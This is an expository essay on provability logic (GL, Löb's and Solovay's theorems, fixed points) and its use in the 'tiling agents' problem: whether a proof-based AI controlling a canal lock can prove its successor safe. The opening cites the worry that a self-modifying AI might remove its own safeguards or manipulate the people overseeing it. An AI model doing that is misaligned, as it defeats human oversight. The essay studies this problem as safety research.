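# Provability logic as a language for specifying when an agent can trust its successor

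## An agent that acts only on proof, and the agent it builds

Provability logic is a branch of modal logic. It adds an operator □ to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and □φ means that a fixed theory of arithmetic proves φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, logicians developed it in the early 1970s to study what such theories can express about their own proofs. About forty years later, a few AI safety researchers applied it to a machine that takes a step only if it has a proof that the step is safe. They asked what such a machine would have to prove about another machine before building it, and whether it could prove this.

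The practical worry behind the question is about AI systems that can change themselves. Abram Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that designers must both give a system desirable properties at the start, such as avoiding catastrophic harm to people, and ensure that it will have no motive to remove its safeguards later, by editing itself or by manipulating the people in charge of it.

In a toy example, a program operates a canal lock. Its goal, G, is for a waiting boat to reach the upper level with both pairs of gates shut. It can open and close valves and gates in any order. It may take an action only after finding a proof, from fixed axioms about water, gates and programs, that the action leads either to G or to ∅, the outcome in which the lock stays as it was. If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which yields ∅. The rule does not rank the actions it allows, so a slow way of lifting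 the boat is as good as a fast one, provided there is a proof for it. In the terminology of *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, the program is a satisficer, an agent that aims to meet a threshold of acceptability rather than find the best option.

The program can now take one more action, in which it writes a second program, loads it into the lock's controller and hands over the valves. The old rule still applies, so the first program (the parent) needs a proof that handing over to the second (the successor) leads to G or ∅. The successor may search for longer proofs than the parent can, or try sequences of valve movements that the parent would never have found.

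The agent and its successor can be the same machine. A program that overwrites part of its own code is also writing a successor, and it needs the same proof about the code that will run afterwards. Demski notes in the project description *seeking collaborators* that the usual picture is one agent at two times.

### Reasoning about a successor without predicting it

If the successor were simple enough, the parent could work out every valve movement in advance and check each one. It can't do this with a successor more capable than itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The parent therefore has to reason about those actions in abstract terms. The report calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor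 Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to imagine minds better than one's own.

The parent can still read the successor's code and confirm, for instance, that the valves move only when the code has checked a valid proof that the movement leads to G or ∅. This is true of every action the successor might take, so the parent can establish it without guessing which one the successor will take. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who first set the problem up formally, built this principle into their notation, which lets the parent mention the successor's actions only inside a phrase of the form "for every action".

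This generality makes trust harder to justify. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an early reply to their work, distinguishes two ways one agent might rely on another's reasoning. It might accept a particular judgement that some action is licensed, or it might affirm in advance that any such judgement the other could ever make is correct. The second is harder, and building a successor requires it. Weaver also considers retreating to the easier case by letting the second agent think but not act. The parent then receives conclusions one at a time and takes the actions itself. For a program rewriting itself, the counterpart is a restriction on which parts of its code it may change. Both restrictions make the problem easier by giving the successor less to do, and a parent that must approve every action has not really handed over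 the task.

According to *Embedded Agency*, this problem disappears in classical Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory in which agents maximise expected utility, because the theory assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so if it knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows which optimal policy its future self will follow. It can't trust its future self in general without also predicting what it will do in detail. Proofs are useful for studying the problem because an agent that searches for them can prove that every action of a certain kind is safe without knowing which of those actions will occur.

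Trust therefore has a narrow meaning in this literature. *Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion took place, equates trust with the ability to prove formally that later agents' conclusions will be true.

The parent's proof also has to cover later generations, because the successor may have reason to build a successor of its own, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the property they wanted tiling. A decision rule *tiles* if an agent that follows it will approve successors that follow the same rule, with similar goals, in a pattern that can repeat without end. Under Demski's slightly different later definition, in *seeking collaborators*, a set of properties tiles if their presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change them. An agent that refuses ever to build or alter anything would seem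 to meet Demski's definition trivially, but it doesn't meet the older one. The proof-based work is mostly about the older definition, where the hard part is getting the agent to approve a successor.

### Where the programme came from

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the original research and refined it in November 2012 and April 2013 at workshops held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano contributed substantially at the first workshop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, stresses that the formalism is meant to expose a difficulty, not to serve as a design for a real AI. MIRI repeated the point two years later, conceding that real agents would probably not base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. But it said that proofs were the best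 formal model of abstract reasoning then available, and that results about them might carry over to something more realistic.

Weaver's reply followed in December 2013. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, studied an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. They found that a naive design leads to incorrect reasoning, which can make the agent put off an important task for ever. Too much trust can therefore be dangerous, as well as too little.

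### Proofs as numbers

A machine can follow the lock program's rule because checking a proof is mechanical. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states that there must be an algorithm that decides whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given list of formulas is a proof.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of this kind for the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke for "the next number" (so 0′ is one and 0″ is two), addition and multiplication. Seven basic axioms govern these, including x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. To prove that one plus one is two, we use the second of these axioms to get 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, which equals 0″ by the first. PA's remaining axioms are the instances of induction. For any formula φ, if φ holds of 0, and holds of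 x′ whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number.

Induction allows PA to prove general statements. For example, x + 0 = x is an axiom, but 0 + x = x has to be proved. The seven basic axioms suffice to prove any single instance, such as 0 + 5 = 5, but proving the statement for all x also requires one use of induction. The parent in the lock faces a similar problem with its successor, because checking any number of individual cases does not prove a claim about every action.

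A theory about locks needs more vocabulary than PA, but it has to include PA or something comparable, because the parent must reason about programs and proofs, and numbers can encode both. Kurt Gödel gave each symbol a number. If 0 is numbered 1, the stroke 2, and the equals sign 3, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 3, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of successive primes encodes the sequence as a single number, 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Factorising 270 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be encoded as a number in the same way. Many other codings would also work.

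The statement that p codes a PA proof of the formula with code n is now a statement about two numbers, and PA can express it with a formula, Proof(p, n). □φ abbreviates the sentence "there is a number p such that Proof(p, n)", where n is the code of φ. So □(0 = 0) is the arithmetical claim that some number p satisfies Proof(p, 270), where 270 is the code of 0 = 0.

Most of the confusion in this subject starts with treating □φ as the same thing as "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ. PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA, which a person or program establishes from outside by producing the proof. □φ is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not prove. If φ has a proof, then PA also proves □φ, because the proof has some code number p and PA can verify by calculation that Proof(p, n) holds. If φ has no proof, this kind of calculation can't settle whether □φ is true, because trying p = 0, 1,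 2 and so on never finishes.

### Consistency, soundness and reflection

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The symbol ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses in the language of arithmetic that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. PA therefore does not prove ¬□⊥. It follows that PA does not prove ¬□φ for any sentence φ, because a theory with even one unprovable sentence is consistent.

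Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Adding the false axiom □⊥, "PA is inconsistent", to PA gives a theory that is consistent but not sound. It is consistent because a contradiction in it would amount to a PA proof of ¬□⊥, and no such proof exists. Suppose a valve in the lock has a controller that runs through the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and closes the valve on reaching one that codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. An agent reasoning in the new theory can prove that this valve will close, but it never will. The agent could open the gates because of that proof and drain the canal, even though its theory is consistent.

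What the parent would like to have, then, is the soundness of the theory its successor reasons in. No single sentence of arithmetic expresses this, because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Logicians use a scheme instead, one sentence for each φ:

□φ → φ

This is the reflection principle. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, distinguish this local version from a uniform one, which covers every instance of a formula by stating that for every x, if φ(x) has a proof, then φ(x). The parent needs the uniform version. If φ(b) is "action b leads to G or ∅", the parent can see from the successor's code that the successor performs b only when φ(b) has a proof, and it needs reflection to infer φ(b) from that.

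A consistent theory cannot in general prove its own reflection principle, □φ → φ. When φ is ⊥, the principle becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the theory cannot prove this. Löb's theorem shows more generally that the theory proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

### Two towers, both written "+n"

One can always add the missing statement to a theory as a new axiom. The resulting theory is stronger but has a missing statement of its own, so one can repeat the step. Papers on self-modifying agents write "+n" for the nth theory in a sequence built this way, but there are two such sequences, which differ in what each step adds.

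The consistency tower starts with PA. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) traces the idea to Alan Turing and notes that, by the second incompleteness theorem, each theory is strictly stronger than the last. The reflection tower starts with a theory T, and each step adds the whole reflection principle for the previous theory, so T^+1 is T plus reflection for T, and T^+2 is T^+1 plus reflection for T^+1.

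The weaker tower is enough for some purposes. Let the parent reason in PA+1 and the successor in PA, and let φ be a claim such as "the water never passes the red mark", where the water level at each moment can be calculated. Then PA+1 proves □φ → φ. If PA proved φ but φ were false, φ would fail at some particular moment, and PA could verify that failure by calculation. PA would then prove both φ and its negation, which contradicts PA+1's axiom that PA is consistent.

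PA+1 does not always let a parent trust a proof that something will eventually happen. The valve that closes on finding a proof of 0 = 1 is an example. "The valve will close" is equivalent to □⊥, so to trust a proof of it, the parent needs □□⊥ → □⊥. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so if it proved this conditional, it would also prove ¬□□⊥, meaning that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. But PA proves its own inconsistency exactly when PA+1 is contradictory, so PA+1 would have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do. The reflection tower over PA adds □□⊥ → □⊥ as an axiom at its first step. A lock program that must get a boat to the top as well as avoid floods will usually need the reflection tower.

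Both towers continue past the finite stages, but the theory at an infinite stage depends on how one describes the sequence of theories below it, as well as on its height. Turing showed that for any true purely universal sentence, there is a description under which iterated local reflection over PA proves that sentence at the stage just after the first infinite one. Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that uniform reflection, carried far enough along suitable descriptions, proves every true sentence of arithmetic. As Pakhomov and colleagues explain, both original proofs rely on contrived definitions of the axioms, which one can recognise as defining the intended theory only if one already knows that the sentence in question is true. An agent that did not know whether its successor was safe therefore could not find out by moving to higher stages of either tower.

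## The logic GL: axioms, Löb's theorem, models and fixed points

Working out by hand whether PA+1 proves □□⊥ → □⊥ takes some thought, and sentences with more boxes quickly get harder. The logic GL, named after Gödel and Martin Löb, turns such questions into calculations. Its formulas are built from letters p, q and so on, the falsehood ⊥, the ordinary connectives and □. A realization assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter, which turns a formula into a sentence of arithmetic when □ is read as "PA proves".

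### Axioms, rules and the conditions behind them

Every propositional tautology is an axiom of GL, including those with boxes inside them, such as □p ∨ ¬□p. Two more schemes concern □ itself:

□(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

The first is the distribution axiom and the second is Löb's axiom. GL also has two rules of inference: modus ponens, which yields ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and necessitation, which yields □φ from φ when φ is a theorem. Necessitation is restricted to theorems because φ → □φ is not a law. For example, ¬□⊥ is true, but PA does not prove it. The converse, □φ → φ, is not a law of GL either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that GL differs in this respect from most logics of knowledge, where whatever an agent knows must be true.

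These axioms and rules come from three facts about PA, which Löb isolated as a tidier version of conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first gives necessitation. The second gives distribution, and it holds because PA can prove that a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ. The third is the first carried out inside PA, and it is the hardest to prove. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, follow the usual route. They show that for any sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check", the theory proves that if the sentence is true, it has a proof. □φ is a sentence of this form.

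The third condition corresponds to □p → □□p, which is not among the axioms above because GL can derive it. Let B be p ∧ □p. Since B implies p, distribution shows that □B implies □p. So if p holds, □B implies both p and □p, which together are B. Therefore p → (□B → B) is a theorem. Necessitation and distribution turn it into □p → □(□B → B), and Löb's axiom then gives □p → □B. But B also implies □p, so □B implies □□p, and therefore □p → □□p. Saitou and Noguchi call this derivation a tedious puzzle and add the formula as an axiom in their version.

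### Löb's theorem

Löb's axiom needs a separate argument. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the status of a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability. Gödel's sentence, which PA proves equivalent to its own *un*provability, is true but has no proof in PA, whereas Henkin's sentence seems at first as if it could be either true or false. Three years later Löb proved a more general theorem, that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. It follows that Henkin's sentence is provable.

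The proof uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, the lemma supplies a sentence S such that PA proves S equivalent to the claim that S's code has the property. Let L be the sentence it supplies for the property "if PA proves the sentence with this code, then φ". Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
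2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by applying the first condition to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by distribution.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distribution again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
8. L, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. □L, by applying the first condition to line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

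The supposition enters only at line 7, so the first six lines hold for every φ, however absurd.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The supposition is then that PA proves ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, and the conclusion is that PA proves ⊥. So if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. In this case, L is equivalent to □L → ⊥, or ¬□L, which makes it Gödel's original sentence.

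Löb's axiom is the same theorem stated inside PA, and it can be proved by applying the theorem once more. Let ψ be the formula □(□φ → φ) → □φ, and reason in PA from the assumptions □ψ and □(□φ → φ). The third condition turns the second assumption into □□(□φ → φ). Distribution combines this with □ψ to give □□φ, and then combines □□φ with the second assumption to give □φ. PA therefore proves □ψ → ψ, so by Löb's theorem it proves ψ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the principle first appeared as a modal formula in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics.

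Since PA satisfies all the axioms and rules, it proves every realization of every theorem of GL. This is the arithmetical soundness of GL.

### A chain of worlds

Proving sentences from GL's axioms is laborious, but there is a much easier way to find out what GL proves. For sentences without letters, such as □□⊥ → □⊥, we can use a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each sentence is true or false at each world. ⊥ is false everywhere, the connectives behave as usual within a world, and □φ is true at world n exactly when φ is true at every world below n.

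World 0 has nothing below it, so □φ is true there for every φ, including ⊥. At every higher world, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. The table gives a few more values.

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
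| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

Let □ⁿ⊥ stand for ⊥ with n boxes in front. This formula is true at worlds 0 to n−1 and false from n upwards. World 0 thus represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent. At world 1 PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. At world 2 PA doesn't prove that it is inconsistent, but it proves that it proves this, and each higher world adds another "proves that".

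Löb's axiom holds throughout the chain because every non-empty set of worlds has a lowest member. Suppose □φ is false at world n. Then φ is false somewhere below n, and there is a lowest such world, m. Since φ is true at every world below m, □φ is true at m, but φ is false there. Hence □φ → φ is false at m, and □(□φ → φ) is false at n. So □(□φ → φ) is false wherever □φ is false, and the axiom never fails. The argument would break down if the chain could descend forever.

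Some formulas with letters can be refuted only in models that branch. One example is □((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p). If this were false at some world on a chain, there would be two worlds below it, a and b. At a, q would be false, but p would be true there and everywhere lower. At b, p would be false, but q would be true there and everywhere lower. Neither world can be below the other, and they can't be the same world, so the formula holds on every chain. But it is false at the top of a model that has two separate worlds under a common one, with only p true at the first and only q true at the second.

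The general models of GL are therefore sets of worlds with a transitive relation "below", in which no path leads downwards for ever. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold in all such models, and that finite trees suffice. Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the completeness result independently. Chains are still enough for sentences without letters. Saitou and Noguchi define the rank of a world as the length of the longest path downwards from it. A world of rank n has worlds of every smaller rank below it and no others, so such a sentence has the same truth value there as at world n of the chain. GL therefore proves the sentence exactly when it is true at every world of the chain. For instance, the last row of the table agrees with the first, so GL proves □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥. The left-to-right direction is the second incompleteness theorem in the form that PA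 itself proves.

### Reading truth off the high worlds

Every row in the table eventually settles on one value, and so does any sentence without letters. If its boxes are nested at most d deep, its value is constant from world d onwards. This is clear for ⊥, and connectives preserve it. If φ is constant from world d onwards, then either φ is true everywhere, in which case □φ is too, or φ first fails at some world m ≤ d, in which case □φ is false from world m+1 onwards.

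It follows that every sentence without letters is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by ordinary connectives. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, describes this normal form theorem as one of the oldest results in the subject. One can write down the combination from the row of values, because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at world n.

If PA is sound, the settled value is also the sentence's actual truth value in arithmetic. Suppose φ is true from world d onwards. Then ¬□ᵈ⊥ → φ is true at every world, because ¬□ᵈ⊥ is false below d. GL therefore proves this conditional, and so does PA. Since PA is sound, the conditional is true. Soundness also makes ¬□ᵈ⊥ true. PA doesn't prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. PA therefore doesn't prove □⊥ either, and so on up to d boxes. Hence φ is true. When the settled value is false, the same argument applies to ¬φ.

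So □□⊥ → □⊥ is true in arithmetic, although it is false at world 1. The numbered worlds represent possibilities that PA can't exclude, but none of them matches arithmetic as it really is, because at each of them some □ⁿ⊥ is true, and every such sentence is actually false.

### Solovay's theorem

Soundness left open whether PA obeys further laws of provability that GL's axioms miss. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that it doesn't:

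GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ f(A) for every realization f.

Here f(A) is the arithmetical translation of A under f. If a modal formula is provable in PA whatever arithmetical sentences replace its letters, then GL proves it. PA may also prove f(A) for a particular realization f when GL does not prove A. For example, PA proves □(0 = 0), but □p is not a theorem of GL.

The hard direction starts from a formula A that GL does not prove. By Segerberg's result, A is false at the top of some finite tree. Solovay turned this tree into a program. He added an extra world above the top, where the program starts. The program goes through all PA proofs in order, and whenever it finds a proof that it will not come to rest at a certain world below its current one, it moves to that world. The diagonal lemma allows the program to refer to itself in this way. Because it only moves down a finite tree, it must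 come to rest somewhere. The realization f maps each letter to the sentence "the program comes to rest at a world where this letter is true". PA proves that if the program comes to rest at the original top, then f(A) is false.

The program never actually moves. If it moved and came to rest at w, it would have done so because PA proved that it would not come to rest at w, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Since the program never moves, PA does not prove that it won't come to rest at the original top. A proof of f(A) would yield a proof of exactly that, so PA does not prove f(A).

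Suppose a tree has one world at the top and two beneath it, and p is true at one of the lower worlds and false at the other. Then □p ∨ □¬p is false at the top. By Solovay's theorem, there is an arithmetical sentence for which PA does not prove this disjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence, because a proof of the sentence or of its negation would let PA prove one half of the disjunction.

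Solovay's theorem has recently been proved in a new way and checked by computer. In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) treat the search for a proof of A as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If A has no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy, which is a finite tree. They encode this strategy in arithmetic instead of the tree of worlds. Their method also works for a logic with two boxes that has no adequate class of models of the usual kind. Saitou and Noguchi checked Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean, completing that part in April 2025 with no AI-generated code. To their knowledge, nobody had previously mechanized the arithmetical side of provability logic.

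A sentence without letters has nothing to realize, so PA proves it exactly when it is true at every world of the chain. In the consistency tower, PA+n has the same theorems as PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, which is true from world n upwards. PA+n therefore proves a sentence without letters exactly when the sentence is true at all of those worlds. The sentence □□⊥ → □⊥ is false at world 1, so PA and PA+1 do not prove it, but PA+2 does.

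The logic S adds □φ → φ to the theorems of GL for every φ and drops the rule of necessitation. Solovay's second theorem is that S proves exactly those formulas whose realizations are all true. S cannot keep necessitation because it proves ¬□⊥, and the rule would then give □¬□⊥, from which □⊥ and a contradiction follow. The principle □φ → φ, that whatever PA proves is true, therefore holds, but PA cannot prove every instance of it. Saitou and Noguchi's version extends the method of high worlds to formulas with letters. They attach an infinite chain to a finite model, and S proves a formula exactly when, on every such chain, it is true from some point on.

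GL is also the logic of theories much stronger and much weaker than PA. De Jongh and others showed in 1991 that Solovay's theorem holds for any theory with a sufficiently simple list of axioms and a natural provability predicate for them, as long as the theory meets two conditions. It must include a modest amount of induction and the fact that 2ˣ exists for every x, and it must not prove a false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". An agent that reasoned in one of the stronger theories would still be subject to Löb's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia also counts this generality as a weakness, because GL cannot distinguish between theories that differ in important ways.

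Theories that violate the second condition can have a different logic. One example is PA plus □⊥, which is consistent but unsound. By a theorem of Albert Visser, which Saitou and Noguchi also mechanized, its provability logic is GL plus □⊥. Only world 0 remains, so every formula that begins with a box is a law.

### Deciding what GL proves

An algorithm can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, although no algorithm can do the same for PA and sentences of arithmetic. The algorithm searches for a tree in which the formula fails, and the formula's length limits how deep the tree needs to be. The search can follow one branch at a time and reuse its memory, so it needs only an amount of memory polynomial in the formula's length. This puts the problem in the complexity class PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, meaning that every other problem in the class reduces to it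 efficiently, so a fast method for all formulas is unlikely.

Sentences without letters are much easier to decide. One fills in a table like the one above for every part of the sentence, up to the world where the values stop changing. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers who use GL to study programs that read each other's code, says that PSPACE-completeness "sounds pretty bad" but suggests that the formulas of interest may be short enough for it not to matter. Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program that was fast enough to check all the examples in their paper on code-reading programs.

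### Self-reference with a unique solution

The diagonal lemma produces a sentence that satisfies a given equivalence, but that sentence is a huge arithmetical formula whose details depend on the coding. The lemma doesn't show what simpler statement the sentence is equivalent to, or whether a different coding could give a sentence with a different truth value. The fixed-point theorem, which de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, answers both questions for equivalences that GL can express.

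Let A(p) be modalized in p, meaning that every p in it lies inside a box. Then there is a formula B, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B). Any formula C with GL ⊢ C ↔ A(C) is provably equivalent to B. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* emphasises that the theorem comes with an explicit procedure for finding B.

The chain shows why B is unique when p is the only letter. If every p lies inside a box, the value of A(p) at world n depends only on the values of p at worlds below n. So p ↔ A(p) fixes the value of p at world 0, then at world 1, and so on. Without the restriction, existence and uniqueness can fail, since p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p.

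Henkin's sentence corresponds to the equation p ↔ □p. At world 0, □p is true because there are no lower worlds, so p is true. At world 1, p is true at the only world below, so □p and p are both true. The same reasoning applies at every later world, so the solution is ⊤ and Henkin's sentence is provable. Its provability also follows from Löb's theorem, since PA proves □p → p.

For Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, □p is again true at world 0, so p is false there. Every higher world has world 0 below it, so □p is false and p is true at each of them. The row is false, true, true, true, the same as for ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Its settled value is true, but PA doesn't prove it because it fails at world 0.

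The remaining combination is p ↔ □¬p, a sentence equivalent to its own refutability, which Saitou and Noguchi call the Jeroslow sentence. At world 0, □¬p is true, so p is true. World 0 is accessible from every higher world, and ¬p is false at world 0, so □¬p and p are false at every higher world. These truth values match the row for □⊥. The sentence is false, but PA can't refute it, because PA would then prove its own consistency.

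When A(p) consists of a single box with a formula inside it, replacing p with ⊤ gives the fixed point. This turns □p into □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, and □¬p into □⊥. It also works when other letters are present, so the solution of p ↔ □(p → q) is □q. One can check this with Löb's axiom, which makes □(□q → q) equivalent to □q. The sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem satisfied L ↔ (□L → φ), whose solution is □φ → φ, so L is equivalent to the reflection principle for φ.

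Uniqueness extends from formulas of GL to sentences of arithmetic. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, start from a stronger form of the result, which they take from Per Lindström's 1996 introduction to provability logic. Writing □⁺φ for φ ∧ □φ, it states that GL proves

□⁺(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ □⁺(p′ ↔ A(p′)) → (p ↔ p′).

Let ψ and ψ′ be arithmetical sentences for which PA proves ψ ↔ A(ψ) and ψ′ ↔ A(ψ′). By the first of Löb's conditions, PA also proves the boxed versions of these equivalences. Substituting ψ for p and ψ′ for p′ then gives PA ⊢ ψ ↔ ψ′. So if two programmers write the same self-referential test in different languages, with different codings of proofs, PA proves that both tests give the same answer, as long as it proves that each test satisfies the equivalence.

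The theorem also applies to systems of equivalences, such as p ↔ □q together with q ↔ ¬□p. A comment on the primer proves this by solving for one letter, substituting the result into the remaining equivalences and repeating. On the chain, one can compute the truth values of all the letters together, world by world. Here, both boxes are true at world 0, so p is true and q is false. At world 1, □q is false and □p is true, so both letters are false. From world 2 onwards, □q and □p are both false, so p is false and q is true. The solutions are therefore □⊥ for p and ¬□□⊥ for q. The same calculation determines what two programs do when each bases its action on proofs about the other.

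## Stating that a successor is safe, and why the proof fails

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write b̄ for the sentence "the agent takes action b". In this notation the lock program's rule, which they call a criterion of action, fits on one line. The program takes b only if

T ⊢ b̄ → (G ∨ ∅).

The program reasons in a theory T, which consists of PA and some axioms about water, gates and programs. Here □ means "provable in T", and it satisfies Löb's three conditions just as provability in PA does.

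Let a be the action of loading the successor and handing over the valves. Before taking a, the parent needs a proof in T of ā → (G ∨ ∅). It reads the successor's code and finds that the successor acts only after checking a T-proof that the action meets the criterion. It also finds that if the successor never acts, the lock stays as it was. With b ranging over everything the successor could do, the parent can therefore prove

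(1) ā → ∀b (b̄ → □(b̄ → (G ∨ ∅)))

(2) ā → ((∀b ¬b̄) → ∅)

and it would like to prove

(3) ā → ∀b (b̄ → (G ∨ ∅)).

Given (3), the rest of the proof is easy. The successor either takes an action, which leads to G or ∅, or takes none, which leaves ∅.

Lines (1) and (3) differ by a single box. Line (1) is about which proofs exist, and line (3) is about what happens to the water. Let φ(b) abbreviate b̄ → (G ∨ ∅). The step from (1) to (3) needs

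(4) ∀b (□φ(b) → φ(b)),

which is uniform reflection for this one formula. Suppose T proved it. A proof of ∀b φ(b) yields a proof of φ(b) for each b, and T can prove this about its own proofs, so □∀b φ(b) → ∀b □φ(b) is a theorem. Together with (4) it gives □∀b φ(b) → ∀b φ(b). By Löb's theorem, T then proves ∀b φ(b). So T proves (4) only if it can already show that every action the successor takes leads to G or ∅, and in that case the parent had no use for (4).

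The same argument applies when the parent reasons under the assumption ā. The successor runs only if the parent has taken a, so both programs can use ā as an extra axiom, and we can replace T in the argument with T plus that axiom.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The designers of the lock may be sure that T is sound, and they may be right, but their confidence doesn't supply the missing proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses that the hypothesis of Löb's theorem concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what people believe about PA.

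### The same argument for one action

GL has no quantifiers, but it can express the case where the successor has only one action available. Let q be "the successor takes the action" and p be "the outcome is G or ∅". The parent would like to argue as follows.

1. q → □(q → p), from the successor's code.
2. □(q → p) → (q → p), by reflection. **This is the line that Löb's theorem forbids**, unless T already proves q → p.
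3. q → p, from lines 1 and 2.

The chain of worlds shows what could go wrong without line 2. At world 0, where T is inconsistent and proves everything, line 1 holds even if q is true and p is false. In that case, the successor finds a proof that draining the canal is harmless and drains it.

Assuming that T is consistent rules out world 0, but the difficulty remains. Suppose the successor does nothing at world 0, so q → p is true there. Then □(q → p) is true at world 1, and line 1 allows q to be true and p false at world 1. T is consistent at world 1 but has proved a false statement about the lock.

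If the successor also acts *whenever* it finds the proof, then q ↔ □(q → p). This is the equation from the discussion of fixed points with the letters exchanged. Its solution is q ↔ □p, so the successor acts exactly when T proves p. Line 3 becomes □p → p, which T proves only if it proves p. The parent can therefore approve this successor only if it could have proved the good outcome itself.

### Parents with stronger theories

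A parent that reasons in T^+1 has (4) as an axiom, as long as each step of the tower adds uniform reflection. It can therefore complete the proof and hand the lock over to a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can't approve another program that reasons in T, so it faces the problem its parent avoided.

Starting with a stronger theory only postpones this. A parent in T^+5 can approve a successor in T^+4, which can approve one in T^+3, and after five handovers an agent that reasons in T controls the lock. Any further successor would have to use a theory weaker than T. Giving the successor of a parent that reasons in T a stronger theory doesn't help either. The stronger theory proves everything T proves, so a parent that could prove reflection for the stronger theory could also prove it for T.

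A chain of successors that starts at an infinite stage must still end, because the stages are ordinals and no sequence of ordinals descends for ever. T^+ω contains all the theories T^+n, so it proves reflection for every one of them, and an agent that reasons in it can approve a successor at any finite stage. But the agent has to choose a particular theory for the successor, and if it chooses T^+1000, a thousand handovers remain. An agent that starts at stage ω+ω could pass to ω+5, go down five steps to ω, and then choose any finite stage, but from there it again has only finitely many handovers left. Restricting the tower to computable ordinals, where a program can decide which of two stages is lower, makes the theories usable by a machine but doesn't change the argument.

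The designers can therefore make the number of handovers as large as they like, and a million generations might be enough for some purposes. The loss of mathematical strength is harder to dismiss, because it begins with the first handover. Each successor can prove less than its parent, and the lost theorems include some ordinary mathematics as well as statements about provability.

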